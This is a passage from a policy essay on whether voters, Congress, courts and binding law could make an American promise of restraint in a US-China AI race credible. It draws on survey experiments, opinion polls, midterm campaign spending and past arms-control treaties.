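Even the 10 or 12 points may be too high. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in July and August 2021. Americans again punished a president who made an empty threat, but they supported a president who broke a promise to stay out no less than one who had been consistent. Kai Quek, however, found in 2017, with a similar design, that people did punish a leader for breaking a commitment to peace. Experiments almost always find a penalty for empty threats, but whether they find one for broken promises of restraint seems to depend on when researchers ask and what situation they describe.

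Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise if they care more about the policy itself. In an experiment, Chaudoin (2012) told Americans that their leader had broken an international trade agreement. People who already supported or opposed free trade hardly reacted. Only those with no opinion on trade policy cared that the leader had broken the agreement.

This would make a promise about AI weakest when it was most important. Voters with no other opinion about a little-known limit on military AI might protect it because they think presidents should keep their word. If the country came close to a decisive strategic advantage, the question would get heavy news coverage and far more people would have a view. Those who wanted the United States to press its advantage would probably forgive the president for breaking the promise, and those who opposed doing so would probably have objected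 even if the president had never made one.

### When voters stand to gain from the breach

Levy and colleagues came close to testing Patell and Guest's doubt that Americans would punish a breach that benefited the country, though they did not tell respondents how the intervention turned out or what it cost. In their new-information version, respondents learned that the president had information showing that involvement was in American interests, and that military experts agreed. Together, these justifications removed the penalty. In a follow-up survey that separated them, each reduced the penalty on its own, the new intelligence by slightly more.

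A president who broke a promise of restraint would almost certainly try to justify it, most obviously by citing intelligence that China was about to break its own promise or had already done so in secret. Voters could not check this claim, and it would sometimes be true. Beijing could anticipate this excuse, so it would discount the promise from the start.

Voters also had more reason to object when the promise in the experiment was broken than they would if a leader broke a promise to a rival. The promise was addressed to the American public at least as much as to any foreign government, and breaking it sent American troops into another country's war. A promise not to exploit an AI lead mainly protects people in other countries. If AI let the United States cripple a rival without losing soldiers, voters would have less reason to object on their own behalf.

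Voters might still punish even a profitable breach if they thought it would make the next agreement harder to get. Levy and colleagues asked respondents about the reasons for their judgements and found that worry about whether other countries would believe future American promises played a large part. This concern would be reasonable as long as the United States still needed agreements, which it might not once it had a decisive strategic advantage.

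If voters don't punish a broken promise, other countries might. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Makito Takei as evidence that audience costs can make assurances credible. The experiment measured how far a broken commitment damages a country's reputation abroad, not whether it leads to punishment at home. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan would announce a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half also read that the build-up departed from that country's earlier commitment to peace. Takei then asked whether they would believe the country's future commitments.

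Learning about the earlier commitment cut the share of people who would believe China by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the drop was 5 points and not statistically significant. On a four-point scale, belief fell by 0.40 for China and 0.16 for Japan. However, people's willingness to work with either government did not clearly drop.

If people elsewhere react as these Americans did, the United States would lose the most trust among people in China, whose government would already be its adversary, and the least among people in allied countries, whose cooperation it would miss more. Takei's experiment does support the more modest conclusion that breaking small promises during the race would damage a country's credibility while the country still needed it. A state that hopes to be believed later therefore has a reason to keep its word now.

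### How large a penalty voters could impose

All these experiments concern invasions, trade or military build-ups, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. They also measure what people say about a single decision, not whether they would vote a president out of office. In four experiments with 7,030 people in two countries, a broken promise lowered people's opinion of the politician on that issue but had little effect on their overall judgement. Participants also made excuses for politicians on their own side. A 10-point drop in approval of how a president handled a crisis would therefore probably reduce the president's vote share by far less than 10 points.

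In the worked example of a rising state, a promise was credible only if the leader's penalty for breaking it was at least 2.2, on a scale where everything in dispute was worth 10. Suppose, generously, that breaking the promise lowers a president's chance of re-election by ten percentage points. The expected penalty is then a tenth of what another term is worth to the president. For the penalty to reach 2.2, the term would have to be worth 22, more than twice the value of everything in dispute.

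The sum depends heavily on what the president wants.

| Assumption | Penalty needed | Value of another term needed |
|---|---|---|
| President values the national gain in full, re-election chance falls by 10 points | 2.2 | 22 |
| President values the national gain in full, defeat becomes certain | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| President cares a tenth as much about the national gain, re-election chance falls by 10 points | 0.22 | 2.2 |
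| President cannot run again | 2.2 | no value is enough |

The third row is the most encouraging. Politicians often care a lot about staying in office, and a president who saw little personal benefit in dominating China might be deterred from breaking the promise by a fairly small risk of defeat. The last row describes the present situation, since Trump is in his second term and the Constitution bars him from being elected again. He could still care about his party's prospects or his place in history, but voters can't punish him by denying him another term. Later presidents who win a second term would also be free of this threat during it.

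These sums differ from Fearon's original theory because they describe a different kind of problem. In the threat example, the payoffs from fighting and conceding were only 2 apart, so an audience cost of 3 could change the leader's choice. With a promise of restraint, the penalty has to outweigh everything the leader could gain by exploiting the advantage. *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems* similarly argues that audience costs can ease information problems, but that theory gives no reason to expect them to help with commitment problems. This fits the record of past crises, in which audience costs reduced the likelihood of conflict only when commitment problems were not the dominant concern.

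In principle the argument is too strong, because a large enough penalty would also solve a commitment problem. But in the experiments on broken promises, voters have not imposed a penalty close to that size. In the experiments reported in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020), tying hands made a signal more credible only when the cost was high, while reducible costs, such as a deposit of chips, helped even when they were low. A government that relies on audience costs is tying its hands, so its promise would gain little credibility from the penalties voters seem likely to impose.

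Small penalties are more useful while Beijing is still unsure that a decisive advantage is possible. In the earlier example of a doubtful rival, Beijing put the chance that the United States would use its advantage at a half, and an American promise had to lower that to a third. Voters could achieve this by deterring one in three of the governments that would otherwise exploit the lead. They would be most likely to deter a first-term president who had made a specific public promise, saw only a modest gain in breaking it and had no new intelligence to cite as an excuse.

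## What the public wants from the AI race

Voters are unlikely to punish a broken promise of restraint unless they wanted restraint and care enough about AI for it to affect how they vote. In 2026 most Americans wanted AI to slow down, but few chose a candidate mainly because of AI, and many also wanted to stay ahead of China.

### Support for slowing down

AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Around 80% of adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half thought the same about competing with China.

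The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults in late September and early October 2025. It found that 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe, and only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible".

Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, asking them to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%. But they preferred mandatory safety standards, which would let companies keep building, to the same ban by 66% to 21%. Some of the support for a ban therefore seems to come from people who mainly want rules of some kind. A president who imposed tough standards and then raced ahead under them might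 satisfy most of these voters.

There is much less evidence about public views on a treaty with China. Respondents to the AI Policy Institute survey backed coordinating AI standards with allies by 55% to 26%, but a deal with allies does not require trusting a rival. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI. People can distrust China and still want a treaty, especially one with inspections, but they might turn against it at the first report of cheating.

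### How answers change when China comes up

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested arguments about a US-China arms race in an experiment they published in 2019. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes, all respondents first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- a National Security Council official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China
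- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war
- Stephen Hawking appealed for AI to serve all of humanity, in an article with the same warning about war

Respondents then judged two statements. One called for more investment in military AI to keep up with China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The other called for cooperation with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages".

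On average, Americans weakly agreed with both cooperation and military investment. Their answers to the two statements were almost unrelated (the correlation was −0.05). Only the Musk article made a clear difference, reducing agreement with the military investment statement by 27%. The Hawking article contained the same warning about war but had no such effect, so the danger of war can't be the whole explanation.

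The nationalist article did not make people more hawkish either. But everyone in the experiment, including those who read no article, had already read about the race with China, so the experiment cannot show how people would have answered if nobody had mentioned a race.

Later evidence comes mainly from polls with different wording. Gallup asked about safety and speed without naming a rival, while Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a poll in which the reason to hurry was staying ahead of China. A Politico poll, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), asked about a pause. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's summary that people were "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind".

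| Poll | Sample | Cautious option | Faster option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | US adults | Keep rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
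| Politico, in The Blaze | 2,064 adults, September 2026 | Pause development to reduce risks | Continue development | 48% to 31% |

Support for speed was about twice as high in the Fox News poll as in the Gallup poll, but China may not explain the whole difference. In the Gallup poll, 11% of people were unsure, whereas nearly everyone in the Fox News poll picked a side. The split in the Politico poll is even closer, perhaps because a pause is a bigger step than careful development.

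America's New Majority Project provides a more direct comparison because it asked the same people twice. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points, to 33%, after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. A reminder about China can evidently change some minds, but two-thirds of respondents still did not choose maximum speed.

Majorities have also supported stricter AI rules when pollsters said the rules might cost the United States its lead over China. Change Research put this trade-off to 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred the stricter rules, and more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). But in the company's March 2025 survey, a majority also wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China's progress.

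CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, also found that most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, yet wanted the country to slow down. The United States can do both only if China slows down too or if the American lead is large enough to give some of it up.

How much Americans value that lead depends partly on which answers one counts as support. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes from a survey of 2,000 people that the public shares Washington's view of AI as a contest the country must win. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports less enthusiasm among 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026. Asked how important it was for the United States to be "the world's leader" in developing AI, 43% said extremely or very important, 34% somewhat,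 and 22% not too or not at all. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to say extremely or very important (54% against 34%).

### How much voters care

Polls taken around the November 2026 midterms seem to disagree widely about how much AI mattered to voters. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan told a panel that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

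The two results are compatible. A voter can call several issues a major factor, but someone asked to name the one that drove their vote will usually choose something else. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher. In addition, the NBC question was about data centres, which people can dislike without having any view on advanced AI.

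Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) gives some idea of why people oppose data centres. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed them in their communities. When the researchers asked for reasons, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry.

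This opposition could still slow the race. Voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data centre capacity. But a government cannot easily promise Beijing this slowdown, since it depends on local voters who mostly had other concerns. Their objections may also be negotiable. In the AI Policy Institute survey, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was to allow them with safety rules and job protections.

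### Whether AI moved votes in 2026

The Democrats won control of Congress, and analysts disagree about how much AI had to do with it. Hashim argues that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, quotes a Republican technology consultant who put the Iran war and its effects at home among the top factors, though he thought the party's ties to the industry had also hurt it. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), however, credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats win. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) bases its argument on exit polls in which most voters called data centres a top issue.

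The best evidence that the issue moved votes comes from the August survey. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives and 25% for the Republican. Opposition to data centres was associated with support for Democrats even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. However, Trump strongly supported building data centres, so people who had turned against him may have turned against data centres as a result, and a single survey can't establish which came first.

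Campaign spending is also hard to interpret. Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI regulation. The table's figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), published before the results of two of Leading the Future's races were known.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
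| Backers | Anthropic and AI safety advocates | Marc Andreessen and other technology investors |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |

Leading the Future has the better record only because it backed many candidates in safe seats. A Republican senator it backed in South Carolina lost, and the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* also lists defeats in House races in North Carolina and Montana. Its clearest success came in June, when Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

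The AI super PAC networks did little to test public opinion in the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that AI super PACs changed tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), Sledge's analysis showed that the two biggest networks had put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The industry's money evidently did not frighten voters into supporting it, but this does not show that a politician would lose office for racing against China.

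Some politicians want to stop the race. The Blaze reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill in September 2026 to ban the development of superintelligence, and that Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead. Sanders has also proposed an international treaty modelled on Cold War nuclear agreements. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said in his victory speech that technology leaders themselves were warning of human extinction.

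Trump has held to the opposite view. Pew Research Center notes his declaration that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) reports that he argued again in September that it must beat China. In the AP-NORC poll later that month, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. He did not need their votes again, but his party did, and the prospect of losing Congress did not persuade him to endorse a pause.

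### What Chinese people think

Chinese survey respondents are much more positive about AI than American ones. In Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited in the magazine Asterisk, more than 85% of Chinese respondents thought AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025) describes an Edelman survey in which 54% of people in China embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17% in the United States. Fewer than 10% of Chinese respondents to a University College London survey worried about AI destroying jobs, according to the South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* (2026).

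People who like AI can still want limits on it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares seven countries and finds support for regulating AI highest in China, Britain and the United States. A pause was less popular than regulation among students at elite universities in a 2024 survey described by the Jamestown Foundation. About 85% wanted the government to regulate AI, but only 35% supported a six-month worldwide pause, while 43% opposed it.

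There is less evidence on how ordinary Chinese people see the race itself. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* (2026), which draws on surveys of 1,428 and 2,506 people between July 2025 and January 2026, finds that they regard the United States as both a threat and a possible partner. An earlier survey by the Carter Center and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, covered by Michigan Public (2025), found that opinion was divided over China's role in the world and that most people saw American economic competition as a major threat. These results do not show whether the public would accept a limit on Chinese AI in return for an American one.

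Censorship makes all these answers harder to interpret, because people may hide opinions that could get them into trouble. Saying whether AI is useful at work carries little risk. Telling a stranger that the Communist Party should give up an advantage over the United States is riskier, so polls are likely to be least reliable on the questions that matter most for restraint.

Even an honest answer depends on what a person has been able to read. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examines more than 60 mainland Chinese media sources that discussed Western essays on AI safety. Many summarised the dangers clearly and urgently, but they often avoided discussing US-China competition and Communist Party control. A reader could learn that AI might be catastrophic without seeing an argument about whether China should race.

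Some of the optimism may also come from fear. Asterisk points out that many Chinese people lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. Someone who expects technology to leave slow adopters behind may rush to adopt AI out of fear, and a survey would count that person as an enthusiast.

### A brake on the race or a spur

Those who think the American public would restrain an AI race can point out that voters prefer caution in nearly every poll, and that the demand for a race seems to come from elsewhere. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how politicians of both parties use the fear of falling behind China as an argument against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes the demand to a mixture of sincere worry and commercial interest, and quotes the China specialist Samm Sacks as saying "attach the word China to anything and you can get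 it done". On this view, a president who slowed AI development would be defying Washington more than the voters.

The opposing view is that nationalism would turn voters against restraint once its drawbacks became visible. Pollsters ask about falling behind while it is still hypothetical. After a Chinese breakthrough, or a cyber-attack using Chinese AI, the same people might blame a president for having paused. The Politico poll suggests that this backlash would start among Republicans. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted development to continue, so a modest shift could produce a majority against restraint within his party.

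A few determined opponents could also outweigh many mild supporters. Suppose 60% of voters want a pause and 30% oppose one, but only 2% of the supporters would change their vote over it, compared with 6% of the opponents. A president who paused would gain 1.2% of the electorate and lose 1.8%. No poll described here directly measures how many voters on each side would change their vote. Polls conflict on whether older or younger Americans are more worried about AI, though Pew Research Center finds that people aged 65 and over are more than twice as likely as those under 30 to put great importance on American leadership.

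Public beliefs about who is ahead complicate both views. In the Pew survey, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, although American labs lead by about half a year. People who believe their country is already losing may see a pause as surrender. If a president convinced them that the United States was ahead, they might think a slowdown was safe, but they might also want to protect the lead.

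For now, there is better evidence that public opinion would slow the AI race than that it would speed it up, but this evidence applies only to a promise to slow down. The polls hardly cover whether the United States should exploit a lead, and the results they do offer would not reassure Beijing. In the AI Policy Institute survey, about three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans wanted to keep AI from America's adversaries, and most people in both parties supported export controls. These voters might approve of a president who built advanced AI more slowly, as long as China did not get it first.

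## Legislatures, courts and changes of government

If most voters would forgive a president for breaking a promise of restraint, someone else would have to prevent it, most obviously Congress or the courts. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that a policy becomes harder to change as more people or bodies have to consent and as their preferences move further apart. By the same logic, a promise that needs many people's consent is hard to make but should also be hard to undo, because a leader who wants to break it has to win those people over again.

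The argument assumes that everyone whose consent a leader needs to make a promise must also consent to ending it. This isn't true of many American promises to other countries.

### Who must agree and who can leave

Suppose that in each four-year term, the president and each house of Congress independently have an even chance of opposing an AI agreement with China. If the president can end the agreement alone, it has a 12.5% chance of lasting three terms. If ending it takes the president and both houses, the chance rises to 67%. This extra protection depends on the three sometimes disagreeing, so if voters always gave one party control of all three, the chance would fall back to 12.5%.

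| Form of promise | Who must agree to make it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators voting | In practice, the president alone |
| Statute | The president and a majority of each house, usually with 60 votes in the Senate | The same people, or two-thirds of each house if the president objects |
| Executive agreement | The president, if existing law gives the necessary powers | The president alone |
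| Oral understanding | The president | The president alone, possibly without telling anyone |

A treaty is the hardest of these promises to make, because 34 senators can block it, but a president can leave one as easily as an executive agreement. The Constitution contains no rule for ending treaties. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued him. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who had the power to end a treaty.

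Congress can pass a law giving itself a veto over withdrawal from a treaty. Since December 2023, US law has forbidden the president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has tested that law, but a similar restriction would make an AI treaty a much stronger promise.

Counting veto players on paper can be misleading. China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to decide on both ratifying and abrogating treaties, a formal check that Washington lacks. But the Communist Party controls the committee, so it cannot refuse the leader and is not really a veto player.

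### Four commitments that ended

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is a close precedent for promising not to seek a decisive advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles so that neither could strike first and block the retaliation. The treaty passed the US Senate by 88 votes to 2 and lasted 30 years.

Congress could obstruct a breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but it could not stop a president from withdrawing under the treaty's terms. In 1985 the Reagan administration reinterpreted the treaty to allow more testing of space-based defences. Senators objected that they had approved a stricter version, and Congress later restricted funding for the tests. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required for withdrawal. Thirty-two members of the House sued, but a federal judge dismissed the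 case.

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015, which limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, had much less protection. Barack Obama did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty, and majorities in both houses opposed it. During the negotiations, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Trump left the deal in May 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying and 63% of Americans in a CNN poll wanted to stay in. He had campaigned against the deal, so leaving it kept a promise to his supporters. China saw this at first hand as a party to the deal.

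Joe Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months. It required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in the White House, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports. The order was a domestic rule and contained no commitment to China. But if a future president used such an order to carry out an agreement with China, a successor could revoke it just as quickly.

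Authoritarian governments also break off agreements, and can do so without an election. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Both houses of the Russian parliament approved this unanimously the next day. Putin had been prime minister when Russia signed the treaty in 2010, so the ruling group was the same, but the war in Ukraine had changed what it wanted. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's numerical limits, but it stopped the inspections and data exchanges that would have let the United States check.

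New START was also the last major arms control treaty that the Senate approved. Polarisation makes existing laws harder to repeal, because the parties cannot agree on what should replace them. It also makes new laws and treaties harder to pass, so presidents make more promises without Congress. A later president from the other party can end those promises the same way, and may please supporters by doing so. An American promise about AI would face the same problems. Beijing would have most reason to trust a law or treaty, but polarisation makes those the least likely forms for the promise to take.

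### Whether democracies keep their agreements

Political scientists have studied larger sets of agreements to see whether democracies are less reliable than other states, since a few well-known cases can't settle the question. In *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, Brett Ashley Leeds (1999) argued that accountability deters democratic leaders from abandoning an agreement, which makes them good partners. But it also makes it hard for them to change course quickly, so they suffer more if the other side cheats. She found that pairs of democracies and pairs of autocracies both cooperate more than mixed pairs do.

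The United States is a democracy and China is an autocracy. On Leeds' account, Beijing should find American promises relatively believable, but Washington should be unusually afraid of being cheated. Her results therefore give some support to the claim about democracies but little hope of an agreement between these two countries.

Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch (2004), however, found in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* that democracies were less likely than other states to come to an ally's aid. They argued that democratic policy tends to shift as different groups gain influence, and that the people who want an alliance in peacetime may not be those who bear its burdens in war. In contrast, Leeds had found in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) that democracies were less likely to violate their alliance commitments. Leeds also found that major powers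 were more likely to violate theirs, which counts against both the United States and China.

The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a broken promise. Many alliances cover only certain enemies or regions, and Leeds checked whether the treaty required a state to fight. A researcher who asks only whether allies joined a war will count some states as unreliable that had never promised to join it.

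*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), by Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel, compares new leaders who rely on the same groups for support as their predecessors with those who rely on different groups. In autocracies, leaders with a new base of support were more likely to break an alliance, but in democracies such a change made no clear difference. This is the best evidence that elections need not make a country's promises unreliable, even when they change the governing coalition.

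However, alliances are formal commitments between friendly states, and they usually have supporters in both parties. The Iran deal and Biden's AI order had neither advantage, and both ended after the presidency changed parties. An alliance also requires a state to act, often in public, so its partner will know at once if it fails to, whereas a state can break a promise of restraint in secret.

### What it would cost to abandon the AI undertakings

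The United States and China have made three commitments to each other about AI since 2024, and the White House has made a separate one with American companies. Congress has not approved any of them.

| Undertaking | Form | Cost at home of abandoning it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, not AI, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Similar passages in each government's account of a Biden-Xi meeting | High, but mostly because of the danger |
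| Dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (September 2026) | Parallel written announcements | Close to nothing |
| Human involvement in major military operations (November 2026) | Bessent's spoken account | Low while nobody can say what counts as a breach |
| White House accord on AI safety (September 2026) | One page, signed by six companies | Bad publicity for a company, and perhaps regulation |

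Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over nuclear weapons two months before Trump took office. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House statement and notes that China's official summary echoed it. The United States had to change little to keep the promise, because the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy had already required a human "in the loop". If a president gave the decision to a machine, Americans would be outraged about the risk of an accidental nuclear war rather than about a broken promise to Xi. The promise is believable mainly because neither government has much reason to break it.

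The US-China dialogue on AI has already lapsed once. Officials held their first formal talks in May 2024, and a Chinese press release that August pointed to a second round (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, 2024). Then the US government changed. Xiao finds it remarkable that the two countries went more than two years without another official meeting (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). There is little sign that the gap hurt anyone politically in either country.

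Both governments have at least put the September 2026 version in writing. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue and the incident channel, and adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the dialogue and the channel in almost the same words. Neither account includes a limit on what either country may build. Trump told reporters on the day of the announcement that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

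A government could also quietly abandon the channel by not reporting an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

Military talks between the United States and China offer a more hopeful precedent. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend copying arrangements such as the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. The maritime agreement dates from 1998 and has survived several changes of party in the White House. China cancelled the meetings in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, but they resumed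 in 2024. The agreement lasted because both militaries wanted to avoid collisions, without either country's legislature keeping it going, and the AI channel may last for a similar reason.

The Shenzhen understanding on human control takes the weakest form of the three. Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" at a press conference but added that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI always to remain under human control, a much vaguer aim than Bessent's rule about military operations. Neither government has explained how compliance would be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough. A president accused of breaking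 the understanding could plausibly reply that it never covered the operation in question.

Congress could make human control a legal requirement, which a later president could not remove alone. Frudd reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026, one of them the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, to preserve human judgement and accountability in the armed forces. Neither has passed. Meanwhile, the armed forces may become more committed to autonomy, since Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September.

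For now the understanding depends on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, which notes that Trump has two years left in office. The remark gives Beijing no reason to expect anything from his successor, though Trump may have meant it as reassurance. Chinese experts watch for political changes in the United States. After the midterms, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that Trump's commitment to stable relations showed that the Republicans' losses had not altered his basic approach to China.

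### Why a promise has to bind companies

Private companies build America's most advanced AI, so a US government promise to limit AI development would depend on how those companies behave. Beijing is unlikely to excuse a breach because a private company committed it. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers who wrote about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

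A treaty would not automatically bind those companies. An international court ruled that the United States had violated the treaty rights of Mexican prisoners, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that neither the treaty obligation nor the president's instruction was binding law in Texas, and Texas executed one of the prisoners. The United States still had an international obligation, but its courts would not enforce it because Congress had not turned it into domestic law.

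Congress can make a treaty harder to abandon by writing its limits into domestic law, as it did with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Senate approved the treaty in 1997, and a 1998 statute made its prohibitions enforceable against private citizens and allowed international inspectors into chemical plants. A cap on training AI models would probably need a similar law, with powers to inspect data centres and punish companies that exceeded the cap. Such a law would add veto players, since a president who left the treaty would still need Congress to repeal the law.

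Even the modest incident channel depends on domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. A government cannot warn its rival about an accident that a company has not disclosed. Biden's order had required companies to share test results, and that requirement might have served as a starting point, but Trump abolished it.

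The federal arrangements that have followed are voluntary. In September 2026 a group of organisations asked Trump, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), to publish the government's framework for reviewing advanced AI systems. Companies can ignore this framework and outsiders cannot read it, so it offers Beijing very little reassurance.

The White House accord, signed later that month, is public. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.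 Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, the article adds. It also reports that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, and that the measures could later become law or regulation.

A company that withdrew would risk bad publicity and might encourage Congress to make the measures compulsory, which could deter companies that want to avoid regulation from leaving. The accord covers how carefully companies develop AI, but none of its four layers limits how fast they develop it or what the government does with the results. Its main value for an agreement with China is that auditors and reporting procedures would be easier to write into law if they already existed.

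### Whether the law would bind only one side

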